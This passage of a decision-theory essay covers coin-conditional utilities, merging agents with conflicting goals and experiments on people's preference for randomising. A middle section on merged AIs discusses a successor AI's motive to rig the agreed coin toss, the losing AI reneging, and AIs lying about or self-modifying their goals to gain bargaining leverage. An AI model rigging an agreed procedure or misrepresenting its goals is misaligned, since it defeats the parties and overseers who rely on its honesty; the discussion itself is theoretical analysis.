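The mother can follow the coin either because her outcomes record the toss or because she keeps her original preference between whole lotteries. Bradley and Stefánsson don't choose between these approaches. Following the coin violates Consequentialism if the outcomes include only who gets the good. If they also include the chances people had, following the coin satisfies Consequentialism formally, though perhaps not in spirit. The descriptions of the original one-off options must then also include those chances, or Reduction fails.

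When the mother can foresee every option, the two approaches can always lead her to the same choices. We can give each outcome the value she places on the complete plan that led to it, as in the triviality proof. If the plan of following the coin is worth 1.1 and every alternative is worth less, she follows the coin on either approach. A simpler tag can lead to different choices if it omits something that matters to her, such as how likely the loser was to win.

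A mother who values the result of the toss and a mother who simply carries out her plan can also act differently when something unexpected happens. Suppose a visiting child arrives after Ben has won, and giving the treat to the visitor is worth 1.15. The first mother, who values the result of the toss at 1.1, gives the treat to the visitor. The second gives it to Ben. She could have added "unless something better turns up" to her plan, but she would then have needed to know how much better it had to be, and the tag supplies that number.

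Writing the toss into the outcome has a practical advantage if she has to leave and the children's father takes over. He made no plan, so he has no resolution to keep. But if he shares her values, he also values Ben's getting the treat after winning a fair toss at 1.1, so he hands it over. The other approach gives the same answer only if he judges the plan from a time before he was involved, which is the move Gustafsson criticises.

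### "They also care about the process"

Recording the toss in the outcome can also excuse too much, because anyone who seems to violate independence can say that they care about the process too. *On The Independence Axiom* repeats Tversky's worry that no behaviour violates the axiom if outcomes can include anything. The author rejects only an applied version, in which outcomes are tangible things such as money or years of life, and complains that people defend this version by falling back on the one that no behaviour can violate.

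One way to test such an excuse is to remove the process the person claims to care about. Thornley had defended Allais's choices by saying that getting nothing is worse when it comes with extra disappointment. A commenter suggested offering people similar choices about a benefit they would never learn of, such as a donation to charity. If they still chose the same way, their own disappointment couldn't be the reason. Another commenter knew of no study that had tried this, though one reader said they would still make the usual choices.

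The mother's behaviour after the toss is another test. If a fair win is worth 1.1 to her and a direct gift 1, she should be willing to give up to 0.1 to follow the coin, and she shouldn't give up anything for a second toss. If she tosses again every time Ben wins, Abbie is practically certain to get the treat in the end, and the mother's concern can't be fairness. If she says she really wants Abbie to win a toss, she should have been willing to use a coin loaded in Abbie's favour from the start.

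We can't use arguments about exploitation to decide which excuses to accept, for the reason Filipović gave when discussing Herb's share swaps. If the mother who tosses ten times values her enjoyment of each toss at more than 0.01, she is giving up 0.09 for something she wants, even though she seems to waste it by not stopping after one toss.

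## Can a coin toss help two agents with different goals merge into one?

The mother tosses her coin because she cares about fairness. Two agents who don't care about fairness may still want a toss, because each prefers an even chance of getting its way to letting the other win. They then need something to carry out the toss for both of them, and an expected-utility maximiser seems unsuited to that.

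### Paperclips and staples

Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to the mailing list SL4, compared cooperation between AIs to cooperation between companies. Companies can trade, but then they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things that the other doesn't. If they merge instead, they avoid some of these problems, but the managers of the merged company may pursue aims of their own. Two AIs might avoid that problem too by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions and handing over all their assets to it. They would only have to check the new AI while building it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what program an existing AI runs.

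Less than two months later, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, described a case in which this merger fails. One AI wants only to turn the universe into paperclips, and another wants only to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the reachable universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both would fail if, for instance, they fought a ruinous war or each converted half the universe, so they have something to gain from a deal.

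Suppose that a merged AI with all the assets would have a 0.90 chance of success if it made paperclips and a 0.89 chance if it made staples. If it maximises the sum of the two utilities, paperclips are worth 0.90 and staples 0.89, so it always makes paperclips. The staple-maker can predict this, so it refuses to merge. Giving staples more weight doesn't help, because once the merged AI prefers staples, the paperclip-maker has no chance of getting paperclips and refuses instead.

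A fair coin toss would give the paperclip-maker an expected utility of 0.45 and the staple-maker 0.445. But the toss is worth 0.895 to the merged AI, which is less than making paperclips for certain. Dai concludes that standard decision theory was designed for individuals and is inadequate for AIs that represent groups.

Dai also says that the staple-maker should hold out for a chance of close to 50 per cent. Readers objected that this depends on what the staple-maker could get without a merger. Suppose that in a war the paperclip-maker would win 40 per cent of the time and the staple-maker 30 per cent, and otherwise both would lose. If a coin selects paperclips with probability q, the paperclip-maker gets 0.90q, which is at least 0.40 if q is at least 0.44. The staple-maker gets 0.89(1 − q), which is at least 0.30 if q is no more than 0.66. Both prefer any coin between these limits to a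 war, but they would have to bargain over which one to use.

The problem also depends on the AIs knowing the chances in advance. If they know only that one item has a 0.90 chance and the other 0.89, and either is equally likely to be the easier one, they can safely merge into an AI that maximises the plain sum. The merged AI will make whichever item is easier, so each original AI expects ½ × 0.90 = 0.45. A coin toss would also give them equal chances, but each would expect only 0.4475 because the coin would sometimes pick the harder item.

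### Why no set of weights will do

We can plot each possible deal as a point, with the paperclip-maker's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the staple-maker's on the vertical axis. Always making paperclips is the point (0.90, 0), and always making staples is (0, 0.89). Tossing a coin to choose between them gives a point on the straight line connecting the two, and the coin's bias determines which point. This line is the AIs' Pareto frontier, the set of deals at which neither can gain without the other losing.

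If the merged AI gives paperclips a weight of w, it values a deal (x, y) at wx + (1 − w)y. This value changes at a constant rate along a straight line of deals, so it is either highest at one end or the same all the way along. The two ends tie when 0.90w = 0.89(1 − w), which makes w about 0.497. At any other weight the AI prefers one of the ends, so no weight makes the fair toss in the middle its single best choice.

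The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a more everyday example in 2025. Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and they want to merge into one agent that maximises a weighted average of their utilities. The merged agent gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, the agent doesn't care how they divide the cake, so the smallest incentive can decide the split. If there are ten cakes and someone offers a few extra crumbs on condition that Bob gets everything, the agent accepts, because the total is now slightly more than ten.

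The difficulty disappears if half a cake is worth more than half as much as a whole one. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studies a machine that two parties build to act for both of them. In one example, a robot can give a cake to Alice, give it to Bob or cut it in half, and each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. A robot that weights their utilities equally cuts the cake, since 20 + 20 is more than 30. Tossing a coin for the whole cake would be worth only 15 to each.

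Even this frontier has straight stretches, such as the one from (30, 0), where Alice gets the whole cake, to (20, 20), where they share it. Suppose Alice has a stronger bargaining position and they settle on the midpoint, (25, 10). With weights of ⅔ for Alice and ⅓ for Bob, every point on the stretch has a weighted sum of 20. With any other weights, one of the ends has a higher sum than the midpoint. They can reach (25, 10) by tossing a coin to decide whether Alice gets the whole cake or they share it. So a toss can be useful even when it isn't between total victory for Alice and total victory for Bob.

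One of Ngo's readers thought that realistic agents have more complicated preferences than these, so their frontier will usually be curved and they can merge without a coin toss. That seems right for agents sharing a cake, but it doesn't help Dai's AIs, for whom an even split of the universe is as bad as a war.

Another reader replied that agents who really value cake in proportion to its amount shouldn't mind an all-or-nothing deal. Suppose half the time their resources would buy 10.2 cakes for Alice or 10 for Bob, and half the time the reverse. A merged agent with equal weights spends everything on whoever would get more cakes, so each expects 5.1 cakes. If they split the resources evenly each time, each would expect 5.05. Ngo accepted this, but replied that the deal fails if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal.

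Sudhir, a doctoral student in computer science, asks why the parties don't choose weights that make every point on the flat stretch equally good. For the two AIs, these weights are in the ratio 0.89 to 0.90. The merged AI is then indifferent between paperclips, staples and any toss, so it may toss a coin if instructed to. But the staple-maker needs a stronger guarantee than indifference, because if the merged AI's chance of success with paperclips rises from 0.90 to 0.901, it must make paperclips. Likewise, an indifferent mother must stop tossing once Abbie says thank you a little more nicely.

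### Tossing first, or building the toss in

A reader of Dai's problem suggested that the AIs hand over their power, toss a coin they both trust, and have a new AI built to maximise the winner's utility function. The new AI is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. The original AIs don't violate independence either, because each ranks the toss between winning and losing. Only the pair, considered as a group, prefers the toss to both results, and the pair doesn't have to be a single agent before the coin lands.

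The alternative is to build one AI straight away and give it a utility function that depends on a coin toss, like the mother's. If the coin lands heads, success with paperclips is worth 1 and success with staples is worth 0. If it lands tails, the values are swapped.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make paperclips | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Always make staples | 0 | 0.89 | 0.445 |
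| Follow the coin | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.895 |

This AI follows the coin, so the paperclip-maker and the staple-maker have the same chances as under the first remedy. A coin-conditional utility seemed to misrepresent what the mother cared about, because it made her indifferent to whether the coin was fair. That doesn't matter here, because the two AIs need their successor to do what they agreed, and it can do that without sharing their reasons.

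The successor also has no motive to renege after the toss. If the coin lands tails, making staples is worth 0.89 to it and making paperclips is worth nothing. Tossing again would not help, because the successor's utilities depend on the first toss. An AI that maximised the plain sum would ignore tails and make paperclips, because 0.90 is more than 0.89.

But the successor does care how the coin lands. Heads is worth 0.90 to it and tails 0.89, so forcing heads would raise its expected utility from 0.895 to 0.90. The gain is only 0.005, but the staple-maker's chance would fall from 0.445 to zero. Under the first remedy, the paperclip-maker has a much stronger motive to cheat, since forcing heads would gain it 0.45. However, the staple-maker is still there to watch the coin, while after a merger nobody is left to object.

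The AIs could remove the motive by adding 0.01 to the utility of every outcome on tails. Tails is then worth 0.89 + 0.01 = 0.90, the same as heads. The change doesn't affect what the successor does after the toss, because it raises the value of all its options on tails equally.

This works only while the estimates hold. If the successor finds a better way to make staples, with a 0.93 chance of success, tails is worth 0.94 and the successor can gain 0.02 by forcing tails. If it instead raises the chance of success with paperclips to 0.95, it can gain 0.025 by forcing heads. The AIs could make the correction change with the estimates, but then the successor's utilities would depend on its probabilities, the same complication that arose when the mother valued chances.

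Tossing the coin before switching the successor on would be safer, since the successor can't influence a coin that has already landed. But if the AIs know the result by then, they may as well build an AI with the winner's goal. Writing the toss into the successor's utility function seems worthwhile mainly when the successor has to start work before anyone can toss the coin, for instance by gathering metal it will need whichever item it makes.

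### A couple waiting for a job offer

Scott Garrabrant gives an example in which an uncertain job offer serves as the coin toss. Alice and Bob, a married couple, must choose a city to live in. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston. Then Bob learns that he has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California, which he would like far more than either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They will certainly go if he gets the job. If he doesn't, they plan to move to Atlanta, because Bob has already benefited so much from the chance of moving to California.

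The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta. Yet they prefer "California if possible, otherwise Atlanta" to "California if possible, otherwise Boston", which violates the independence axiom.

Garrabrant's theory, *geometric rationality*, ranks a group's options by a geometric average of its members' expected utilities. For two people with equal weight, this gives the same ranking as multiplying their expected utilities. Garrabrant doesn't assign numbers to the couple's preferences, but these fit the story.

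| | Bob's expected utility | Alice's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Boston | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| California | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 8.2 | 3.6 | 29.52 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 8.6 | 3 | 25.8 |

Boston beats Atlanta when they are the only options, but Atlanta is the better fallback if California turns out to be impossible. The plan to go to California if possible and otherwise to Atlanta doesn't by itself require a new theory, because an agent that maximised the sum of the two utilities would do the same. The sum is 13 for California, 7 for Atlanta and 6 for Boston. But that agent would choose Atlanta even if California had never come up. To prefer Boston in that case, it would have to count Alice's utility less than two-thirds as much as Bob's, and to prefer Atlanta as the fallback, more than two-thirds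 as much, so no fixed weights can produce both preferences.

If the job falls through, Alice and Bob keep to their plan and won't pay even a penny to switch to Boston, just as the mother abides by her coin. One reader objected that both would do better with a kind of insurance, in which Bob compensates Alice for moving to Boston. Garrabrant replied that he had deliberately chosen a big decision, for which efficient compensation isn't obviously possible.

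A commenter thought the couple could satisfy the independence axiom by using a "fact-conditional" utility function, a coin-conditional utility with the job offer in place of the coin. The commenter gave Bob utilities of 0 for Atlanta, 0.5 for Boston and 1 for California, and gave Alice 0.3 for Atlanta and 0 for the other two. The merged agent uses Bob's utilities if the offer comes and Alice's if it doesn't.

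| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob gets the offer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bob doesn't get the offer | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

(The comment itself puts the 0.3 in the last row under California. This must be a slip, because it is Alice's utility for Atlanta, and without it the agent would have no reason to prefer Atlanta to Boston.)

This agent goes to California if Bob gets the offer and to Atlanta if he doesn't, with an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. The commenter found it more natural for agents to care about events in the world than to have preferences that depend on probabilities.

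The function gives the right plan when the chance of the job is 80 per cent, but the rule that multiplies expected utilities doesn't recommend the same plan for every chance. Let p be the chance of the job, and suppose that the couple always take it if it comes. If it doesn't, let them choose Atlanta with probability x and Boston otherwise. With the commenter's utilities, Bob's expected utility is p + 0.5(1 − p)(1 − x) and Alice's is 0.3(1 − p)x. Their product is highest where its slope in x is zero, which means that

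p + 0.5(1 − p)(1 − 2x) = 0, so x = ½ + p/(1 − p),

or x = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

| Chance of the job | Chance of choosing Atlanta if the job doesn't come |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 20% | 75% |
| One-third or more | 100% |

Under the product rule, the couple toss a fair coin between Atlanta and Boston when there is no chance of a job. As that chance, p, rises, Bob gives up more of his chance of Boston. The commenter's function always sends them to Atlanta, so it agrees with the rule only if p is at least one-third. When p is 10 per cent, its plan has a product of 0.027, compared with 0.045 for a 61 per cent chance of Atlanta. The couple could write a second coin into the function to get the right odds at 10 per cent, but those odds would be wrong at 20 per cent. So no fixed utility function can replace the rule when p changes.

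(The supposition that they always take the job matters. Without it, the product rule would have them turn down the offer three times in eight at p = 0.8, because with these utilities Alice gets nothing from California.)

The couple may only need to make one plan, and the commenter's fixed function handles that case correctly. If Garrabrant's couple make their plan when the chance is 80 per cent and hear the next day that it has fallen to 10, they would still keep to it. But the function doesn't describe their preferences in general, because a couple who first made their plan at 10 per cent would need a different function.

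### Trust and reneging

Ngo's more practical objection to tossing a coin is that the loser has a strong incentive to renege. If the coin selects paperclips, the staple-maker gets nothing by keeping the deal, whereas on the earlier figures it would still have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war. The AIs must therefore hand over their power before the toss, as the first remedy requires.

Ngo doubts that agents can usually merge safely. A married couple might make the most consistent decisions if one partner made all of them and took the other's wishes into account. But the partner with all the power would have little reason to keep considering those wishes, so the other would be unwise to agree. People and countries therefore tend to keep some power of their own, even if their joint decisions are sometimes inefficient.

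The parties may also lie about what they want. In Ngo's example, one agent claims that it gets very angry without cake, hoping for a larger share. Dai originally proposed that both sides watch the merged AI being built. A reader suggested that the original AIs could also prove what program they run by letting the other side help build their replacements. Ngo replied that this works only if the program contains an explicit utility function, which a neural network that nobody can interpret does not. Even an AI with an explicit utility function might turn itself into one that really gets angry without cake, if this improved its bargaining position enough.

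The reader thought that a superintelligent AI could probably discover another AI's real goals from historical records or simulations. Ngo was unsure, because an equally intelligent opponent would put as much effort into deception. Another reader expected AIs to develop ways to verify how each other works, since both would gain from an honest deal. None of this has been tried on superintelligent AIs, so the disagreement is about what future AIs will be able to prove to each other.

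Ngo would rather have agents merge into a procedure that each does best by following. To share a cake, one person can cut and the other choose. Neither needs to know what the other wants, and the person who cuts has a reason to cut evenly. But an even cut is useless to the paperclip-maker and the staple-maker, because each needs 60 per cent of the universe and would get only half. They could instead divide the chances by having one name a bias for the coin and the other choose which side to take, which gives the first a reason to name something close to even odds. This gives them a fair coin without an exchange of utility functions, but it doesn't stop the loser from reneging.

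Sudhir thinks that Ngo's complaint about lying confuses outcomes with the mechanisms for reaching them. A weighted sum of utilities describes which outcome the parties should reach, and nobody proposes to reach it by asking them for their utilities. In a perfectly competitive market with no transaction costs and no hidden information, people's trades maximise a weighted sum of their utilities without anyone reporting them. This is a fair reply about lying, but a market also needs someone to enforce its contracts, and the two AIs may have no such authority.

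### Merging agents who disagree about the facts

Dai's second example shows that a merger can also fail because the parties disagree about probabilities. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it will cost a dollar. Both value the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. If they stay separate, each makes an attempt that it values at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If they merge into an AI that averages their beliefs, the new AI gives each combination a probability of 45 per cent and values an attempt at 1.35, so it tries neither. The AIs foresee this and refuse to merge.

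Critch shows that averaging the beliefs is the mistake. When parties know each other's beliefs and don't want to revise their own, a policy is on the Pareto frontier only if it evaluates each party's prospects using that party's own beliefs. Suppose each AI gets the contents of the safe if its own guess is right. A machine that follows Critch's rule then tries both combinations, because each attempt is worth 2.7 according to the AI that would benefit from it.

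The machine must also change the parties' weights as it learns. If it starts with weights w₁ and w₂ and observes o, it should choose the action that maximises

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o],

where P₁(o) is the probability that the first party gave to the observation, and E₁[U₁ | o] is that party's expected utility in the light of it. The party whose beliefs predicted the observation better therefore gains influence over what the machine does.

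Critch illustrates this with the cake that is worth 30 whole and 20 halved. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot starts with equal weights and sees red, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake is worth 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, and cutting it is worth 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10. So Alice gets the cake if it looks red, and Bob gets it if it looks green. Before the robot looks, each values this arrangement at 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for sharing the cake.

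No robot with fixed weights can do the same, because it gives Alice the whole cake only if her share of the weight is at least two-thirds, and gives it to Bob only if her share is at most one-third. The colour in effect settles a bet that both Alice and Bob expect to win. The two AIs could make a similar bet instead of tossing a coin. If each were 90 per cent sure of winning, the paperclip-maker would expect 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81 and the staple-maker 0.9 × 0.89 = 0.801, far more than a toss offers them.

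It is unclear how often agents could make such bets. Critch says the assumption about the parties' knowledge of each other's beliefs is critical, because people normally revise their views when they learn that someone else disagrees. If Alice and Bob both came to think red was as likely as green, the bet would be worth only 15 to each, and they would do better to cut the cake.

The proof of the theorem uses an imaginary coin toss that decides, before anything else happens, both how the world works and whose goals count. On heads, the world is as Alice believes and the robot should satisfy Alice, and on tails the same goes for Bob. If heads has probability w₁, maximising expected utility over this toss is the same as maximising w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]. The robot never sees the coin, but it can treat its observations as evidence of how the coin landed. When the cake looks red, the probability of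 heads rises from 50 per cent to 90, and Alice's weight rises with it.

An AI that maximises an equally weighted average of the two utilities behaves as if a hidden coin toss had determined whose goal counts. The paperclip-maker and the staple-maker have the same beliefs, so the AI can't learn how the coin landed from anything it observes. Its expected utility is 0.45 from making paperclips and 0.445 from making staples, so it makes paperclips for ever. The AI with a coin-conditional utility can see the coin, so it can pursue whichever goal the toss selects, with an expected utility of 0.895.

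When the parties have the same beliefs, Critch's weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum. The rule then doesn't determine which point to choose on a flat stretch of the frontier, and some of those points may be worse for one party than not merging. Critch suggests altering the parties' utility functions very slightly so that the frontier curves. For Ngo's ten cakes, we could value c cakes at c − 0.001c². An even split is then worth 2 × 4.975 = 9.95 in total and giving everything to one person is worth 9.9, so an agent with equal weights divides the cakes evenly. The paperclip-maker and the staple-maker will still need a real coin, because half a universe of paperclips is still a failure and no slight alteration of this kind will change that.

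## Do people value the toss itself?

The paperclip-maker and the staple-maker want a coin toss only because neither will let the other have everything, but the mother wants one even though she isn't bargaining with anyone. So far, the only evidence for her preference is that it sounds reasonable. Economists have tested whether real people share it and whether they will pay to act on it.

Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher (2013), in *On the Difference between Social and Private Goods*, asked 56 people to imagine being a mother with two children and one candy. About 95 per cent chose to toss a coin. Another 101 people read that the candy was green, and that one child liked green best while the other preferred red. A mother who was indifferent about which child got the candy would now give it to the one who liked green, but 67 per cent still chose the coin. However, respondents gave up nothing by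 choosing the coin, and their answers don't show why they wanted to toss it.

A person could want a coin toss for at least five reasons. We can tell them apart by asking what the person would accept instead of the coin.

| Why she tosses | What else she would accept | Description that fits her |
|---|---|---|
| She wants a fair procedure | A die, but not the kindergarten teacher | Procedure tag |
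| She wants everyone to have a chance | A die or the teacher, and to some extent a loaded coin | An outcome that includes the loser's chance |
| She doesn't want to be responsible | Anyone or anything else that decides | Toss as outcome |
| She is unsure of her own tastes and hedges | Any mixture, including one she makes herself | No natural one |
| She is indifferent | Anything, but she won't pay for it | The original outcomes |

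### Ten cents for a random choice

Sandroni and colleagues ran their main experiments in Munich in 2008, with real money. In the basic version, 92 participants formed pairs, and one member of each pair chose for both. The chooser could take €7.50 and leave the partner nothing, take €5 for each of them, or have the computer pick between these two options with equal odds. Other participants faced variations on this choice.

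| Options | Kept the money | Gave some up | Let the computer pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| €7.50 for the chooser, or €5 each (46 choosers) | 44% | 28% | 28% |
| Nearly the same, but a random choice costs each person 10 cents (48 choosers) | 46% | 33% | 21% |
| €1 for the chooser, or €1 for the Red Cross (60 choosers) | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| €7.50, or €5 and a coffee mug with tea bags (48 choosers) | 54% | 40% | 6% |

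(In the second row, the partner got 50 cents when the chooser kept the money, so that there was something to deduct from.)

Someone who maximises expected utility over these amounts of money never strictly prefers the random choice, however much she cares about her partner. If she were indifferent, she would avoid the ten-cent charge, but a fifth of the choosers paid it, so indifference can't explain every decision to randomise. The drop from 28 to 21 per cent wasn't statistically significant, but with fewer than 50 choosers in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

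The Red Cross didn't know about the choice, so those choosers can't have been trying to impress the recipient. The mug choice tests whether people randomise out of carelessness or because they like lotteries. Few people randomised, and the share stayed low, at 8 and 11 per cent, in two further versions without the tea bags.

Sandroni and colleagues did not try to separate the remaining motives, which include the desire for a fair procedure, for fair chances and for a good opinion of oneself. But their design counts against coin-conditional utilities, because a computer made the draw. With no coin to watch, the choosers can't have wanted the result to match heads or tails.

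Some of them may have wanted a compromise. The random choice gives the chooser €6.25 on average and the partner €2.50, which lies between the two sure options. Suppose someone values a plan at her own expected euros plus the square root of her partner's expected euros. Keeping the money is worth 7.50, sharing it is worth 5 + √5 ≈ 7.24, and the random choice is worth 6.25 + √2.50 ≈ 7.83. She randomises, but she doesn't value the toss itself, because she would be just as happy with a certain €6.25 for herself and €2.50 for her partner.

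To explain the choices in Munich with expected payoffs, we need a curved function like the square root. Sandroni and colleagues list an early version of Saito's theory among those that can explain preferences like these. But if we use his formula with Fehr and Schmidt's model of envy and guilt, nobody strictly prefers this lottery, whatever weight they give to chances. The chooser never has less than her partner, so only guilt applies, and guilt grows in proportion to the gap. The lottery is therefore worth exactly the average of the two sure options, whether she judges it by chances or by results.

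### Giving away chances

Munich's choosers could only have even odds. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010), in *‘Give me a chance!’*, let people set the odds themselves. Their 128 participants, mostly students in Amsterdam, played versions of the dictator game, in which one person (the dictator) divides something with a passive recipient. Each dictator had ten tokens to divide, and the tokens' value depended on the round. With prizes of €20 for each player, the main versions were:

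- Certain: each token is worth €2.
- Competitive: each token is a 10 per cent chance of winning €20, and exactly one of the two players wins.
- Independent: each token is again a 10 per cent chance of €20, but the players have separate draws, so both or neither can win.

The competitive version tests for the mother's preference. Either the dictator or the recipient wins the €20, so a dictator who would rather win it herself should keep all ten tokens. If she gives away even one, she prefers a 90 per cent chance of her favourite result to certainty.

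Most dictators kept everything, but 35 gave away at least one token in the certain rounds, and these people also shared their chances of winning. With the €20 prizes, they gave an average of 2.43 tokens in the certain version, 1.98 in the independent version and 1.34 in the competitive one. In the competitive version they therefore gave up an average of €2.68 in expected winnings to give the recipient only a chance of a prize.

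A dictator who cares only about results would have given nothing in the competitive version, and one who cares only about chances would have given the same in both lottery versions. Krawczyk and Le Lec conclude that people care about both. The evidence that chances matter is stronger than the evidence that results do, which depends on the difference between the two lottery versions. That difference was borderline for these 35 people (p = 0.05) and weaker in an analysis of all the rounds and prizes (p = 0.12).

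Most gifts did not create a fair toss, since dictators who shared gave anything from one token to five. Someone who gives two tokens has in effect chosen a coin loaded four to one in her favour. An outcome that includes the recipient's chance describes what she wants, but the tag "after a fair toss" doesn't.

Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, ran a similar experiment with 152 students at the University of Maryland. Each dictator divided 100 tokens in six tasks. In one task, the dictator's own payment was certain and the tokens bought the recipient a chance of a prize. The expected payments for any division were the same as in the ordinary dictator game, so a dictator who cared only about expected payments should have divided the tokens the same way in every task. Dictators generally gave less when the recipient got only a chance of money. But most of those who gave something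 in the ordinary game also shared chances in ways that a concern for final payments alone can't explain. The more generous they were in the ordinary game, the more likely they were to equalise the chances.

Brock and colleagues also concluded that people care about both chances and results. In a published comment, Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016) replied that the data only weakly support the claim that chances alone can't explain the behaviour. They pointed out that giving didn't differ significantly between the most relevant tasks, that the tasks differed in what was disclosed, and that the argument depends on people being neutral towards risk. The last point seems important because a dictator who thinks a one-half chance of €10 is worth less to the recipient than a certain €5 may give less of the chance without caring about unequal results. The Amsterdam comparison avoids this problem because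 a token buys the same chance in both lottery versions.

These dictators were dividing things between themselves and someone else. An experiment by Karni, Salmon and Sopher (2008) comes closer to the mother's situation, because a third person could give up some of her own chance of a prize to make the procedure fairer between two others. According to Sandroni and colleagues, a substantial share of participants did so. But every option was a lottery, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone preferred a lottery to each of its possible results.

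### What the loser thinks of the procedure

A procedure tag also implies that, if a fair toss improves the result, the child who goes without should find losing a toss easier to accept than losing in some other way. The evidence on this comes from games in which the person who does badly can refuse the result. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything.

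Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005), in *Fair Procedures*, added lotteries to such games. According to Sandroni and colleagues' summary, people rejected unfair offers more often after a biased lottery, or when the proposer could have made a fair offer. Bolton and colleagues also studied a game in which two players want to agree but prefer different agreements. The pattern of acceptances and rejections was similar whether the proposal added to the game was an even lottery or an even division.

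This is more direct evidence than the dictator games that people value a fair procedure. People accepted a poor result from one procedure but gave up money to refuse it from another, as we would expect if the procedure is part of the outcome. Some responders may have rejected the result because they wanted to punish the proposer, though. The responders also never chose between a lottery and its results, so the experiment doesn't test whether people strictly prefer the toss.

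### Randomising when nobody else is affected

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) found that many people randomise between gambles that affect only themselves, whereas the mug experiment suggested that people want lotteries only when someone else is involved. Their 80 participants, students in Los Angeles, chose one lottery from each pair they were shown. In one pair, the safer lottery paid 38 tokens with probability ¾ and 77 otherwise, and the riskier one paid 16 or 94 with equal odds. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar.

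In one part of the experiment, participants knew they would see each question three times in a row. Only one randomly chosen round from the main parts of the experiment would count for payment, so choosing the safer lottery twice and the riskier one once amounts to a lottery between them, with odds of two to one in favour of the safer one. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers either lottery should choose it all three times, but 71 per cent of participants changed their answer on at least one question.

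In an earlier part of the experiment, participants could also pay one token, or five cents, to have a simulated coin choose for them. Of the 80 participants, 29 per cent did so at least once. They randomised in both ways almost only on questions where neither lottery was clearly better.

Indifference is a poor explanation, because an indifferent person wouldn't pay for the coin. The similarity of the lotteries' estimated expected utilities didn't account for the pattern either. Changing moods don't explain it well, since participants typically answered the second and third repetitions within about two seconds. The experimenters afterwards asked participants why they had changed their answers, and two coders agreed on how to classify 52 of the explanations. Of these 52 participants, 41 said they had changed their answers deliberately. Only one mentioned indifference. About 70 per cent of the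 deliberate group gave reasons such as hedging, diversification or the riskiness of the options, and 10 to 12 per cent mentioned delegating the decision.

Agranov and Ortoleva illustrate hedging with a model of a person who has several utility functions and judges each option by the least favourable one. In a simplified version, she has two functions, one cautious and one bolder. The safer lottery is worth 10 under the cautious function and 6 under the bolder one, and the riskier lottery is worth 6 and 10. Each lottery is therefore worth 6 to her, but a fair coin toss between them is worth 8 under both functions, so she prefers the toss.

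We could add "after mixing" to her outcomes and give it a bonus of 2. This would reproduce her choice but misdescribe her preferences, because once she has the riskier lottery, the fact that a coin selected it gives her no reason to like it better. The mixture helps only before the draw, by improving her worst case across the two views, so it is more accurate to say that her preferences violate independence.

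Agranov and Ortoleva repeated the test in three short experiments. With stakes ten times as high, 13 of 26 students at Caltech changed their answers. In the other two experiments, 34 per cent of 47 students did so when choosing between payments at different dates, and 42 per cent of 57 students did so when choosing how to divide money among three people. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli replicated the original finding in *Beyond Noise* (2025). They report that the difficulty of the task doesn't explain it, and that people randomise when salient features of the lotteries conflict, such as the probabilities of the best and worst prizes.

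Few people randomised over the mug, probably because most of them knew whether they wanted it. It may be harder to know how much one cares about a stranger's €5, and if so, some of the choosers in Munich were hedging too. In a survey of the evidence, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) report that the desire to randomise is correlated across different kinds of choice, including social ones.

One detail from Munich suggests that hedging doesn't explain all randomising. The choosers in the basic version also answered hypothetical questions about Allais's gambles, and 35 per cent gave answers that violate expected utility theory. Only one person gave such answers and also let the computer divide the money. If the two were unrelated, we would expect four or five. In Los Angeles, by contrast, people who made Allais's choices were more likely to vary their answers. The numbers are small, but they suggest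 that many people who randomise between themselves and a partner have a different reason from people who randomise between gambles.

### Leaving the decision to something else

Some people may toss a coin because they don't want to decide. In *Flipping a coin*, Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2018) studied applications to German universities through a central clearinghouse. As Agranov and Ortoleva describe the system, applicants had to submit several rankings of universities at the same time, and only one ranking would matter. A significant share submitted contradictory rankings, although they had no strategic reason to. Such applicants leave the choice between universities to the clearinghouse.

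Dwenger and colleagues also ran experiments, in which between 15 and 53 per cent of participants chose lotteries over certain allocations. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that participants often chose a stochastically dominated lottery, which rules out indifference for anyone who understood the options. They explain the results by aversion to responsibility. If they are right, treating the toss as an outcome describes these participants well, because the participants care that someone or something else decides, and would be as happy with a die or the kindergarten teacher as with a coin.

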